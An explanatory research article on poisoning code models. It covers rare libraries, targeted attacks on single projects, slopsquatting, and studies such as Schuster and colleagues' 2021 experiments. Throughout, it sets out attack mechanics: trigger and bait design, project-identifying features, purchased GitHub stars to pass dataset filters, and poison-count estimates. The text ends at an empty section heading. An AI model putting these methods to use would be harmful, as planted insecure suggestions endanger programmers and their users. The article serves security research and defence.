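# Poisoning code models through rarely used libraries and API patterns

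## How code models learn to use libraries, and how poison gets in

A code model is a language model trained on source code to complete or write programs, either alone or inside an assistant or agent. Most programs rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for tasks such as encryption or image processing, and a code model learns how to call a library from examples in public code. Data poisoning means adding crafted examples to that training data so that the trained model misbehaves as an attacker wants, for instance by suggesting a call that makes a program vulnerable. The attacker's examples may have more influence when a library is rarely used, because it may appear in only a handful of files, while a popular library has many legitimate examples. Code models also sometimes refer to packages that do not exist, and an attacker can publish a real package under the invented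 name.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works on tokens, short pieces of text that may be a whole word or part of one. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. It writes by picking a likely token, adding it to the text and repeating the step. Consider a Python programmer who has typed this much:

```python
from Crypto.Cipher import AES

cipher = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_
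```

AES is a standard encryption algorithm that works on fixed-size blocks. The missing word is the mode, the rule for handling a message of many blocks. ECB encrypts each block separately, so identical blocks produce identical ciphertext, and an eavesdropper learns something about the content. CBC mixes each block with the one before it, which hides these repeats. The program runs without errors in either mode, so a programmer who accepts a suggestion to use ECB may never notice the problem.

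During training, the model predicts real files token by token, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters to lower the average of −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. If the model gives CBC a probability of 0.9 and ECB 0.05, −log p is about 0.1 when the file uses CBC and about 3.0 when it uses ECB, and the larger value produces a stronger correction. Over many files, this pushes the probabilities toward the proportions in which programmers chose each option in similar code.

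In *You Autocomplete Me*, an early study of poisoning in code completion, Schuster, Song and colleagues (2020) give an example from network code. A Python program that opens an encrypted connection has to name a protocol version. The most common choice in the GitHub repositories they checked was PROTOCOL_SSLv23. This happened to be a safe choice, because the option excludes the broken versions SSLv2 and SSLv3 despite its confusing name. Deep TabNine, a commercial completion tool of the time, usually suggested the same option.

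Depending on the model's design, "similar surroundings" can include anything in the file, such as import lines, comments, copyright notices and variable names. Schuster and colleagues studied Pythia, which read code as a syntax tree and ignored comments, and a model built on GPT-2, which read raw text, including comments. Both used only what came before the cursor. Many later models also use the code after it, because their developers train them to fill gaps by cutting training files into three parts and moving the middle part to the end.

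### Where outside text enters

Code models get most of their training data in pretraining, when developers train them on up to trillions of tokens. Public GitHub repositories are the main source of code, but web pages also supply some. For *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA extracted about 428 billion tokens from pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. The cleaning step kept code snippets, configuration blocks and API references, which list the calls a library offers. A model can therefore learn how to use a library from a tutorial on a personal website.

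Developers of leading coding models now often add a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's recipe in detail. About 41% of the tokens come from merged pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project accepted, and any linked issues and review discussions. Another 20% come from whole repositories, and 10% from records of AI agents at work. Outsiders can write issues and propose changes on most public projects, though a maintainer normally has to approve a change before it merges.

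Some of those agent records include web searches. Singhal and colleagues train only on the agent's own turns and leave out the text its tools returned, so the model does not learn to reproduce a web page the agent opened. But the page may still have shaped the agent's later turns, which the model does train on.

Fine-tuning teaches the model to follow instructions and use tools, and much of the data is synthetic. Singhal and colleagues used about 430,000 agent records at this stage, most of them generated by another model, GLM-5.2. With synthetic data, outside code reaches the new model indirectly, through what the older model learned from it.

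Users' behaviour is a newer source of training data. GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026 it would train on data from individual users of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless they opt out. The data include suggestions that users accept or modify, the code around the cursor, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. Business and enterprise accounts are exempt, and GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) rules out training on the stored contents of private repositories. Since anyone can open a free account, an attacker could in principle supply some of this feedback, although one account's share would be tiny.

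An assistant also reads documents while it works, such as a library's manual or a search result. This text does not change the model's parameters, but it becomes part of the context from which the model predicts its next token, so it can steer an answer immediately. An attacker who controls such a document can influence answers without poisoning the training data.

### Which repositories get in

Anyone with a GitHub account can publish code, and a repository's owner can change its files at any time, so the risk of poisoning depends heavily on how dataset builders choose repositories. Many have relied on GitHub stars, a mark of approval that any user can give to any repository. Schuster and colleagues noted that about 600 stars were enough to put a repository among the top 5,000 for Python, that one person can give stars from many accounts, and that several websites sold stars. In *Generalized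 Adversarial Code-Suggestions*, Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger (2025) put the price at around two dollars each, so 600 stars would cost about $1,200. They also note that several large code datasets, including CodeParrot, StarCoder and The Stack, require no stars.

Dropping the requirement made sense because filtering by stars can make a model worse. BigCode, an open research collaboration, tested a minimum of five stars for *SantaCoder* (2023), a small code model. The filter removed more than 60% of the data by volume, and the model trained on the rest did worse in all three programming languages tested. Its pass@100, the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 attempts, fell by 3 to 6%. The gap opened early in training, which suggests the loss of volume was not the only cause.

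As of 2026, the largest open code dataset is Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, which draws on 224 million GitHub repositories. The version meant for training keeps 173 million of them. Forks, which are copies of other repositories, needed at least five stars to be crawled, but other repositories had no minimum. Hugging Face warns that the data may contain malicious code. Nvidia and JetBrains trained models on earlier versions of the dataset, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

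The training version of The Stack v3 still uses stars to choose among nearly identical files, keeping only the copy from the repository with the most. A doctored copy of a famous project's file will therefore normally be dropped in favor of the original, but an original from a repository with no stars has no such advantage.

Other developers do set a minimum number of stars. For the pretraining data of *daVinci-LLM* (2026), the team crawled GitHub itself and kept repositories with at least ten stars. It then added an existing NVIDIA code collection, for which it describes licence checks and the removal of duplicates but doesn't mention stars. Minimums are more common in data used to teach models software engineering. Singhal and colleagues take pull requests only from repositories with at least ten stars, and *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses nearly the same rule. The *Beam Model Technical Report*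 (2026) describes excluding repositories with few stars or no recent activity. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) has the strictest of these recent rules, taking its training tasks for coding agents from the 15,000 most-downloaded Python packages and from repositories with at least 500 stars and five contributors.

An attacker can buy ten stars for about $20 at the price Rubel and colleagues quote. Projects that use an obscure library are often small and little known, so a ten-star minimum could remove many of the legitimate examples of that library while doing little to keep out a determined attacker.

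Builders also screen the files themselves. *UltraData-Code* (2026) lists the usual steps as identifying the language, checking licences and metadata, removing generated or sensitive content, and removing near-duplicates. None of these steps tests whether a call is secure. Some teams also use a model to score quality. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), developers trained a small scorer to imitate a larger model's judgements and ran it over code from The Stack v2 and GitHub. Such a score might catch an insecure call, but a tidy, working file can still contain one.

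### Triggers, baits and targets

Suppose an attacker wants programmers to use ECB. The trigger is the surrounding code where the attacker wants the insecure suggestion to appear, here the unfinished call to AES.new. The bait, which some papers call the "payload", is the insecure completion, ECB. Clean examples are the unpoisoned training examples of the same context, usually with the secure completion, such as files that use CBC. Good bait has to look plausible as well as be harmful, because a programmer must accept it.

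In much other research on poisoned models, the attacker adds the trigger to the input during the attack. Here the victims type the input, and Rubel and colleagues observe that they will not add a trigger to help the attacker. The attacker therefore has to choose a trigger that programmers already write.

An untargeted attack aims at every file that contains the trigger. A targeted attack aims only at certain files, such as those of one company or project, and should leave everyone else's suggestions unchanged. The attacker therefore needs a targeting feature, which is text that marks the victim's files and is rare elsewhere. Examples from Schuster and colleagues are a company's copyright line, a developer's name and email address, and the line "import sqlparse" in the sqlparse library's repository. The attacker can find such text in the victim's public code. If the code is private, the attacker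 may be able to guess it, since a company's name often appears in its files. A module that only one project imports is in effect an extremely rare library, so experiments on targeted attacks are also relevant to poisoning through rare libraries.

In data poisoning, the attacker only contributes training examples, and the developer still controls the training process. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the trained model directly, for example by fine-tuning it on crafted files. This takes more access, such as control of an editor plugin that contains the model or of the server that trains it. The attacker doesn't have to get files past a repository filter, and clean examples in the original training data matter less because the attacker trains the model last. A high success rate for model poisoning is therefore weak evidence about what an outsider with a GitHub account could do.

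Papers do not use these words consistently, as Fendley, Staley and colleagues (2025) complain in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*. "Targeted" is the most likely to mislead. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Security of Language Models for Code*, use it for an attack that pushes a model toward one particular wrong answer, whoever the user is. By that definition, the attack that suggests ECB to everybody is targeted. In the sections that follow, "targeted" describes attacks on a chosen group of files.

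### Import names, install names and invented names

Before a program can use an outside library, somebody has to install it, usually from a package registry, a public store of packages listed by name. Python's main registry is PyPI, and JavaScript's is npm. The command "pip install numpy" downloads the package registered on PyPI as numpy, and the line "import numpy" then makes it available in a program.

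A library's install name and import name often match, but they don't have to. To use OpenCV, a popular image-processing library, a Python programmer installs opencv-python and imports cv2. The Python Packaging User Guide's *Distribution package vs. import package* gives the example of Pillow, another image library, which programs import as PIL. PyPI does not enforce any link between the names, and the guide warns that installing whatever name appears in an import line may bring in an unintended or even malicious package. A code model therefore has to learn the install name separately. Source files are full of import lines, but the install name tends to appear only in places such as a README or a list of dependencies.

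Package hallucination is a model's reference to a package that does not exist in the registry. By itself, this only causes an error when somebody tries to install the package. The danger is slopsquatting, in which an attacker registers a package under a name that models invent, so that people or agents install it. The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the training data, because they can find candidate names by asking models for code and noting which packages are missing from the registry.

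The word "slopsquatting" is a play on typosquatting, the older trick of registering misspelled versions of legitimate names. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Hallucinations Create “Slopsquatting” Supply Chain Threat*, Seth Larson, developer in residence at the Python Software Foundation, coined it. It spread in 2025 through a short post defining it, which Willison (2025) quoted on his weblog.

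An obscure library might be exposed to both kinds of attack because the model has little unpoisoned code from which to learn the right call or the right name. It is much less clear that attackers gain from this in practice. Few people use such a library, so an attack would have few victims, and a model that has seen little of it may make mistakes that no attacker chose. The question is whether rarely used libraries are easier targets than common idioms, such as choosing an AES mode, and if so, why.

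## Why few examples should make a target easier

The case for expecting rarely used libraries to be easier targets rests on four claims:

- When a code model completes a call, it roughly follows the proportions in which its training files completed similar calls.
- A rarely used library has few clean examples.
- Publishing a hundred crafted files costs an attacker about the same for an obscure library as for a famous one.
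- A poisoned file influences the model about as much as a clean one.

If all of this is true, the same hundred files make up a much larger part of what the model learns about the obscure library. The claims about scarcity and cost seem fairly safe, but those about proportions and equal influence are more doubtful.

### A counting model

Suppose a context, such as an unfinished call, has N clean examples that all use the secure completion, and an attacker adds m examples that use the bait. If the model gives the bait probability p, its average loss on these examples is −[m log p + N log(1 − p)] / (N + m). This is smallest when

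p = m / (N + m)

so a model that fits these examples perfectly suggests the bait exactly as often as it appeared. With m = 100:

| Clean examples (N) | Probability of the bait | Chance that at least one of ten suggestions contains it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 61% |
| 100 | 50% | over 99% |
| 50 | 67% | over 99% |

The last column corresponds to a common measure called Attack@k, the share of test prompts for which at least one of k sampled completions contains the bait. Taking ten samples makes a weak attack look much stronger. With 100 poisoned examples, a tool that shows only the most likely completion would never show the bait for a library with 1,000 clean examples but would always show it for a library with 50.

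The attacker needs fewer poisoned examples if the clean ones use different secure modes. If 150 clean files are split evenly among three secure modes, each mode has 50 files, and 100 poisoned files make the bait the most common single choice, with 40% of the total.

The formula depends on the number of training examples of this particular context, not on the size of the whole training set.

Small experiments give the counting model some support. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained models of up to about 3 billion parameters on maths problems with both correct and wrong answers. When the wrong answers followed one consistent rule and were as common as the correct ones, the models usually gave each about half of the probability. When these wrong answers made up 60% of the data, the models preferred them in 72% of pairs, and at 80% they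 preferred them in 90%. Random errors got a little less probability than their frequency would predict. An 86-million-parameter model gave the correct answers 59% of the probability when random errors were equally common. An attacker's bait is consistent by design, so it would probably not lose probability in this way, although code is very different from synthetic arithmetic.

A theoretical conjecture also suggests that rarer targets are easier to poison. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if even the most efficient learner needs n clean samples to get a case right, no defence can tolerate more than roughly T/n poisoned samples in a training set of size T. If a library appears in one file in a million and a learner needs five examples of it, n is about 5 million files, so the limit for a training set of 100 million files is roughly 20 poisoned files. If the library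 were ten times as common, the limit would be roughly 200.

### Concept sparsity in image generators

The argument about rare libraries follows one that Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) made about image generators in *Nightshade*. These systems train on hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, but only a small fraction of the captions mention any one concept. Shan and colleagues called this "concept sparsity". Poisoning one concept may therefore take far fewer than the millions of samples that many people had assumed.

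They measured it in LAION-Aesthetic, an open dataset of 600 million image-caption pairs, treating every noun as a concept. Over 92% of concepts each appeared with fewer than 0.04% of the images, or 240,000. Even "dog" appeared with only about 0.1%. They also measured semantic frequency, which adds the images for closely related words such as "puppy", and more than 92% of concepts still each had under 0.2% of the images.

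Their simplest attack, which they tried on 121 concepts, paired captions about one thing with pictures of another, such as dog captions with cat pictures. They trained a model from scratch on a million pairs, with an average of 2,260 clean images related to each concept. Adding 500 poisoned pairs made the model draw the wrong thing 82% of the time, as judged by people, and 1,000 pairs raised this to 98%. They also attacked three pretrained models while updating them on 100,000 new images. Those models had already been trained on an average of 986,000 related images per concept, yet 750 poisoned pairs succeeded 85% of the time and 1,000 succeeded more than 90% of the time.

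The counting model badly underestimates these results. It gives 18% for 500 poisoned pairs against 2,260 clean ones, and about 0.1% for 1,000 against 986,000. The second estimate is probably so low because the models had already trained on nearly all the clean images before the final update. If about 0.1% of the 100,000 new images showed dogs, that update contained roughly 100 clean dog pictures and 1,000 poisoned ones.

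Shan and colleagues then optimised the poisoned images so that they all pushed the model in the same direction. About 100 were usually enough, and 50 had a 70 to 80% success rate.

They found that the simple attack worked better on sparser concepts across 15 objects. The correlation was weak when they measured sparsity by the word alone and strong when they included related words. They also varied the amount of clean data used to train the model from scratch. The number of optimised images needed for 90% success rose linearly with the number of related clean images and was about 2% of that number. The counting model also predicts a straight line, but in that model the bait gets half of the probability only when m equals N. By that standard, each optimised image had at least 50 times the influence of a clean one.

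The straight line and the importance of related examples probably carry over to code, but the specific poison counts probably don't. A sparse concept in *Nightshade* can still have 200,000 pictures, while an obscure library may have a few dozen files. The optimised images depend on slight pixel changes that people don't notice. Code has no close equivalent, because changing a token usually changes the program. Shan and colleagues also counted any wrong picture as a success, whereas an attacker who poisons a code model needs one particular insecure call in a program that still runs.

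### What counting leaves out

Code models also learn from similar APIs. A model trained on little code for a small encryption library has still been trained on code for many larger ones, and library designers often reuse each other's function and argument names. One way to model this is to count each of R related clean examples as a fraction w of a direct one. The bait's probability becomes m / (N + wR + m). With N = 50, m = 100, R = 10,000 and w = 0.05, it falls from 67% to 15%. This protects users only if the related code is secure. If programmers often use the insecure option in similar libraries, that code helps the attacker.

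Poison can also spread to related concepts. When Shan and colleagues poisoned a concept with 100 images, the attack succeeded 85% of the time on that concept and 76% of the time on the most closely related ones, but had no visible effect on distant ones. Poison aimed at a popular library might therefore also affect obscure libraries related to it.

Studies of classifiers give another reason to doubt that counts are enough. In *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023), a group's size alone did not correlate strongly with how easy it was to poison. A better predictor was how little fit to the clean data the model had to give up to get the group wrong. In *Fragile Giants* (2024), small groups were harder to poison because the models did not extend the bad behaviour to the whole group. But poison made up a larger share of the total data for larger groups,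 so the study did not compare groups of different sizes using the same number of poisoned examples.

Models also memorise rare examples, and Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, explains why this can be the best strategy. He treats data as a mixture of many subpopulations, most of them rare. A learner with a single example from one of them can't distinguish a useful rare type from a meaningless outlier, so it does best to memorise the label in either case. In his example with 50,000 types and 50,000 samples, about 17% of the samples are the only one of their type, and a learner that fails to fit them is about 7 percentage points less accurate than it could be. The same reasoning applies to wrong labels. A learner can infer the right label for a mislabelled example from many correctly labelled neighbours, but if the example has no neighbours, no other data contradicts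 the wrong label and the learner should memorise it. One insecure call to a library that appears nowhere else in the training data is an isolated example of this kind.

Feldman's theory is about classification, and the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) says it is unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. A file may also appear only once or a few times in a language model's pretraining, which makes the model less likely to memorise a single example.

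Some examples have more influence than others. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested 12 models with 10 poisoned training examples each. Repeating the target five times within each example raised the average success rate from 26% to 58%. An attacker could presumably do something similar by repeating a call within a file.

Clean examples can even strengthen an attack. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) instructed a model to answer in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, and a second copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. Their explanation is that the poisoned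 data alone can't show whether the task or the name is responsible for the behaviour. Clean examples of the same task rule out the task, so the model connects the behaviour with the name. This only works if the trigger is absent from the clean examples.

Finally, later training stages can override pretraining. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, continued training eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 false statements for each fact they altered. The models then favoured the false capital on 95.8 to 100% of direct questions, even though the correct answers must be extremely common in pretraining data. The effect was much smaller on decisions that relied on the fact. In a guessing game built from the models' yes-or-no answers, false choices rose by only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points. Similarly, a poisoned code model might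 use the bait far more often when completing a single line than when writing a whole program.

User feedback can have a similar effect. *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) used poisoned feedback to push a model toward switching off certificate checks in `requests`, one of the most popular Python libraries. The model's rate of choosing an insecure version over a secure one rose to 53%, despite the large number of clean examples of `requests`.

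### Five things that can be rare

"Rare" can refer to the victim's identifying text, the API, the bait, an API too new to appear in the training data, or a package name that doesn't exist. Each affects an attack differently.

Rare identifying text helps an attacker target a specific project. Almost no clean files contain a private project's module name, so few clean examples counteract poisoned files that include it, even when the attack targets a call as common as AES.new. Clean files that make the same call without the module name might even help the attacker, as in the experiments by Clarke and colleagues, by training the model to associate the bait only with that project.

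The counting model applies to rare APIs, where having few clean examples should make the bait easier to install, unless the code model has learned good habits from similar libraries. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) similarly suggests that attackers may find it easier to saturate the web's text in a human language that has little of it.

A rare bait should be harder to teach. Plenty of public code uses ECB, so an attacker only has to make a familiar option more likely. An unfamiliar function name starts with a probability close to zero, and the model has to learn the whole sequence of tokens. In *PoisonForge*, targets that were more common in web text, such as "birds" and "1997", were easier to elicit than "Guatemala" or "Michael Jackson". This is only a correlation, and the targets also differed in other ways. If rare baits are harder to teach, the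 ideal target would be a rare API with a common insecure option.

If an API is newer than a model's training data, that data contains no examples of it, clean or poisoned. But an attacker might publish examples early and dominate those in the next training run, or an assistant might search for documentation and find the attacker's page. In a similar case involving news, *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025) concluded that chatbots' occasional references to Kremlin-linked sites reflected gaps in the available information, not deliberate manipulation of the models.

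For a package name that doesn't exist, N and m are both zero, so the counting model makes no prediction. Slopsquatting depends instead on how often models invent the same name.

### The rival view

The main alternative is that the amount of clean data hardly matters. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of very different sizes, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest.

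This conflicts with the counting model less than it seems to. Their trigger was a special phrase that presumably appears in almost no ordinary text, so N stayed near zero however much clean data they added, and the counting model also predicts a constant success rate in that case. The two views differ on common contexts. Taken literally, the fixed-number view implies that poisoning AES.new takes no more poisoned examples than poisoning a call that appears in 50 files.

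Souly and colleagues also found that 100 poisoned documents were not enough. The counting model can't explain this, because it predicts that a single poisoned example is enough when N is zero. Clarke and colleagues likewise needed a minimum number of poisoned examples, however much clean data they added.

An attacker may have to meet two requirements: a minimum number of poisoned examples to teach the behaviour at all, and a number that grows with the competing clean examples. If the minimum were 250 and the second requirement were 2% of the clean examples, as for the optimised images in *Nightshade*, the second would exceed the first only above 12,500 clean examples. A library with 50 clean examples would then be no easier to poison than one with 5,000. These numbers come from very different systems, so the true crossover could be far from 12,500, but some crossover seems likely.

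### Predictions

Experiments could test these ideas in several ways:

- If researchers fix the number of poisoned examples and add clean examples of the same call, an untargeted attack should become less successful. If it doesn't, that would be strong evidence for the fixed-number view.
- Adding unrelated clean data should make little difference. Both views predict this, so such experiments can't decide between them.
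- Below some number of clean examples, further rarity should stop helping the attacker.
- A rare API with popular, secure relatives should be harder to poison than an equally rare one without them.
- The popularity of the API should matter less in attacks targeted at one project, because the project's own name is already rare.
- The advantage of rare APIs should shrink when the poison enters late in training, since even well-established facts can be overturned at that stage.
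- Unpoisoned models should make more mistakes with rare APIs. Researchers therefore need to measure how often an unpoisoned model suggests the same insecure call before they attribute it to an attack.

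## Experiments that targeted one repository or one module

Schuster and colleagues ran the first experiments on targeted poisoning of code models and presented the final version at USENIX Security in August 2021. Their models were tiny by today's standards, and their attacks often relied on module names that hardly any other project imports.

### Finding text that marks a project

Schuster and colleagues began their attack by looking for features that distinguished the target project's files from those of other projects. They collected names the programmers had chosen, such as module names, and passages of up to five lines from the top of each target file. They discarded anything that also appeared in the other projects' files and kept the few features that together covered the most target files.

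Features that identified a repository's files were usually easy to find. Two module names covered 77% of the files in vj4, a platform for programming contests. A line naming the programmer covered 92% of the files in Sugar Tensor, an add-on for the TensorFlow machine-learning library. None of 1,000 files sampled from other repositories contained either project's features. Among more than 200 repositories with over ten files each, three features covered more than half of the files in 50% of repositories, or in 60% if comments counted as features. These features almost always appeared in fewer than 1% of files from other repositories.

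### Why the attacker also supplies secure examples

The attacker then writes two groups of training files, both based on ordinary code from other projects. The insecure examples contain the targeting feature and complete the trigger with the bait, such as ECB. The secure examples leave out the feature and complete the same trigger with a safe option, such as CBC. The secure examples contain nothing harmful, but they are still part of the poison. Most attacks on encryption modes and protocol versions also included a third group of files that used the same module in other ways, so that the model would keep completing those lines correctly.

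The secure examples confine the attack to files with the targeting feature. If the attacker supplied only insecure examples, the model could reduce its loss by predicting ECB after every AES.new call, whatever else the file contained. When half of the attacker's files use CBC in the same call, that prediction is wrong for those files. The targeting feature is the only consistent difference between the two groups, so a model has to use it to predict both well. Clarke and colleagues' experiment with the user called Michael worked similarly, except that the contrast came from ordinary data.

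In the counting model, the attacker's secure examples add to the legitimate ones in files without the targeted feature, so the attack can make the insecure suggestion less likely than before for everyone else.

### Models, baits and poison counts

Schuster and colleagues trained on 2,800 of the 3,400 most-starred Python repositories that passed a file-size filter and held back the rest for validation and testing. Their GPT-2 model had over 100 million parameters. Pythia was an older design, a recurrent network. Each model took 12 to 15 hours to train on a single graphics card.

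They used three baits: ECB mode, the broken protocol version SSLv3, and a low iteration count for password-based encryption. The iteration count is how many times a program repeats a calculation to turn a password into a key. More repetitions make passwords slower to guess, and the usual advice was at least 1,000. Pythia could not learn the iteration-count bait because it predicted only attributes, such as the MODE_CBC in AES.MODE_CBC, and an iteration count is a plain number.

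Each group of examples normally had 800 files. For targeted data poisoning of GPT-2, the team raised this to 3,000 insecure and 3,000 secure files, dropped the third group and repeated the feature several times in each insecure file. The standard version was presumably too weak, though they don't give a reason. For model poisoning, they fine-tuned the finished model on only the poisoned files.

For the encryption and protocol baits, the researchers also simulated an editor that suggests only attributes the module has. They removed every other completion and rescaled the remaining probabilities to add up to one. The "confidence" figures below are these rescaled probabilities, so they are higher than the probabilities the model would assign to the same words without this filtering.

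### Three real projects

For case studies, Schuster and colleagues randomly picked three held-out repositories whose code already set an encryption mode or a protocol version. All three attacks used model poisoning on GPT-2.

One of the projects was Remi, a small library for building graphical interfaces. Many of its files contain the line "import remi.gui as gui", which the attack used as its targeting feature. One of Remi's example programs sets a protocol version, and the programmer had chosen the secure TLS 1.2. The attack raised the probability the model gave SSLv3 from 6.0% to 98.2%.

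The second project, basicRAT, is a demonstration of a remote-control tool. Its marker was a standard line declaring the file's text encoding, followed by blank space and an empty comment. About 10% of training files had the encoding line, but only 0.1% of sampled files had the whole pattern. Since 2% of the training repositories contained code that chose an AES mode, Schuster and colleagues estimated that outside basicRAT the marker would pick out about two files choosing an AES mode per 100,000 repositories, assuming the pattern and the use of AES are unrelated. At that rate, the 2,800 training repositories would contain about 0.06 such files. After the attack, the model's confidence in ECB for basicRAT's first encryption call rose from 3.8% to 100%.

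The third project, a music downloader called NetEase, has its name in a comment at the top of every file. Confidence in ECB there also rose from 3.8% to 100%.

The attacks did not seem to make insecure suggestions more likely outside the targeted projects, which suits the attacker. In files from other projects, average confidence in SSLv3 fell from 12.4% to 0.7% under the Remi attack, and confidence in ECB fell similarly under the other two attacks. But the researchers had only four such files for each kind of choice, and in two instances SSLv3 entered the model's top five suggestions although its average probability had dropped.

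### Leakage to other projects

To get more test cases, the team chose ten held-out repositories and inserted trigger lines at random places in files that contained a targeting feature. They did the same in files from other projects. This table gives the share of cases in which the bait was the model's first suggestion. Before the attacks, every share was below 4%.

| Model and bait | Model poisoning, target project | Model poisoning, other projects | Data poisoning, target project | Data poisoning, other projects |
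|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, ECB | 73.6% | 0.3% | 49.5% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2, SSLv3 | 69.6% | 0.8% | 46.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-2, low iteration count | 71.5% | 0.1% | 37.7% | 25.4% |
| Pythia, ECB | 27.3% | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pythia, SSLv3 | 58.2% | 3.3% | 96.7% | 11.7% |

With model poisoning, GPT-2 suggested the bait in most of the target's files and almost nowhere else. Data poisoning, the only version an outsider with a GitHub account could carry out, was less effective in the target and leaked into other projects. A programmer with no connection to the target would have seen ECB as the first suggestion 22% of the time, up from zero. This leakage harms programmers the attacker wasn't targeting and gives many more people a chance to notice the attack.

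Schuster and colleagues report the leakage without explaining it, but the training procedures suggest a reason. In model poisoning, GPT-2 went through the poisoned files five times, and the attacker corrected only the completions under attack, so all of that training was about when to choose the bait. In data poisoning, GPT-2 read the whole corpus once, and the poisoned lines were a small part of it. It is easy to learn that ECB has become more common after an AES call, but harder to learn that this depends on a line further up the file, and GPT-2 seems to have only partly learned that dependence.

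The confidence figures fit this account. If GPT-2 had ignored the targeting feature, the 3,000 insecure and 3,000 secure examples would have pushed its confidence in the bait towards 50% in every file, or a bit less once the clean examples are included. If it had used the feature perfectly, confidence would have been near 100% in the target and near zero elsewhere. For low iteration counts, confidence was 39.8% in the target and 36.8% elsewhere, so the model barely distinguished the two. For ECB, it was 48.7% in the target and 32.0% elsewhere.

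Pythia's result for SSLv3 also fits. Data poisoning reached 96.7% in the target with 11.7% leakage, and Pythia had gone through its training data 30 times and predicted only attributes. Pythia did not learn ECB at all under data poisoning, which fits less well, and the study does not explain why.

Data poisoning left the models' overall accuracy unchanged but damaged completions close to the bait. In the targeted ECB attack on GPT-2, the accuracy of the first suggestion for other AES attributes fell from 21% to 0%, probably because the attackers had left out the third group of examples. Someone writing AES code might notice the wrong suggestions. The defences the team tried either reduced the model's accuracy or discarded large amounts of legitimate code.

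### How much of this was due to rarity

The rare text mostly determined who saw the bait. Targeting weakened every GPT-2 attack in the study, including those that used model poisoning. An untargeted data-poisoning attack with 800 insecure files made ECB the first suggestion 100% of the time, while the targeted one managed 49.5% with 3,000. This is partly because the attacker's own secure examples compete with the bait whenever the model fails to detect the rare text. On Pythia, however, targeting raised the rate for SSLv3 data poisoning from 39.5% to 96.7%.

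GPT-2 only partly treated files with the project's name as a separate case, and clean code from everywhere else still influenced its answer. This complicates the prediction that a project's own name gives the attacker a context with no clean examples, which holds only if the model treats those files separately.

The attacked API was supposed to be common, but it wasn't very common in this small corpus. If 2% of the 2,800 repositories chose an AES mode, only about 56 did, so the 800 poisoned files may well have outnumbered the clean ones. After the untargeted attack, GPT-2's average confidence in ECB was 88.2%. The counting model gives that figure if there were about 107 clean examples, or roughly two per repository, which is plausible. However, Pythia gave ECB 0.0% after training on the same repositories with the same kind of poison, and counts can't explain a gap that large between the two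 models.

A current training set contains vastly more code that uses AES, so in an untargeted attack 800 poisoned files would be outnumbered by many more clean examples. The targeted results should therefore hold up better on larger datasets than the untargeted ones. This can't be tested with the study's results, because Schuster and colleagues did not vary the API's popularity or the feature's rarity while keeping the number of poisoned files fixed.

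Several choices in the design probably flatter the attack:

- All the target repositories came from the held-out test set, so the models had never trained on their files. This is realistic for private code. A popular public project would normally be in the training data, and its own files would pair the targeting feature with the secure choice.
- The team selected projects that were easy to identify, with at most three features covering at least 75% of the files and appearing in fewer than 5% of files elsewhere.
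- The researchers extracted the features from the same files they later tested. A real attacker would have only an older version of the project, and would have to hope that new files contain the same text. That is a fairly safe bet for a core module's name.
- The success rates cover only files that contain a feature. In vj4, 23% of the files contain neither of its two features and would escape.
- For data poisoning, the team used nine repositories and assigned each bait to three of them, so the 49.5% for ECB is an average over three projects.

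The inserted trigger lines could distort the results in either direction. A line that sets an encryption mode in the middle of an unrelated file gives the model less helpful context than real encryption code would. But the feature was often further from the trigger than in the poisoned files, which makes the attack harder. The three case studies used real calls, but they relied on model poisoning.

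The models also had a much simpler task than current assistants, since they chose only one attribute or number at a time. *TROJANPUZZLE* (Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues, 2023) poisoned models of up to 2.7 billion parameters to suggest longer pieces of code. Later work also relies less on rare triggers to target an attack. Rubel and colleagues define the trigger as any pattern in the prompts of a particular group of users. *Poison with Style* (Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) used a code-formatting style that many programmers share. Its fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter model wrote code with missing input checks in 90.9% of relevant real files in that style and 5.8% of the others. An attacker who controls the training can therefore confine an attack with a fairly common marker.

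None of the attacks by Schuster and colleagues planted a bait in a rare library's own functions. The Remi case comes closest, because the programmer was passing the protocol version to Remi's own "start" function. The unpoisoned model's first suggestion there, at 35.9%, was a setting for checking certificates, which isn't a protocol version, and the usual safe choice had only 28.0%. For basicRAT's ordinary AES call, the same model had given CBC 91.7%. This is a single example, but it suggests that models make less confident predictions for unfamiliar calls, which would make those predictions easier for an attacker to change.

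An attack on a rare library's own API might also avoid much of the leakage. The trigger would include the library's function name immediately before the completion, where it should influence the model's output more reliably than an import line at the top of the file. The attacker also wouldn't need secure examples to protect other projects, since few of them would call the function.

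## Experiments that changed which API call or library is suggested

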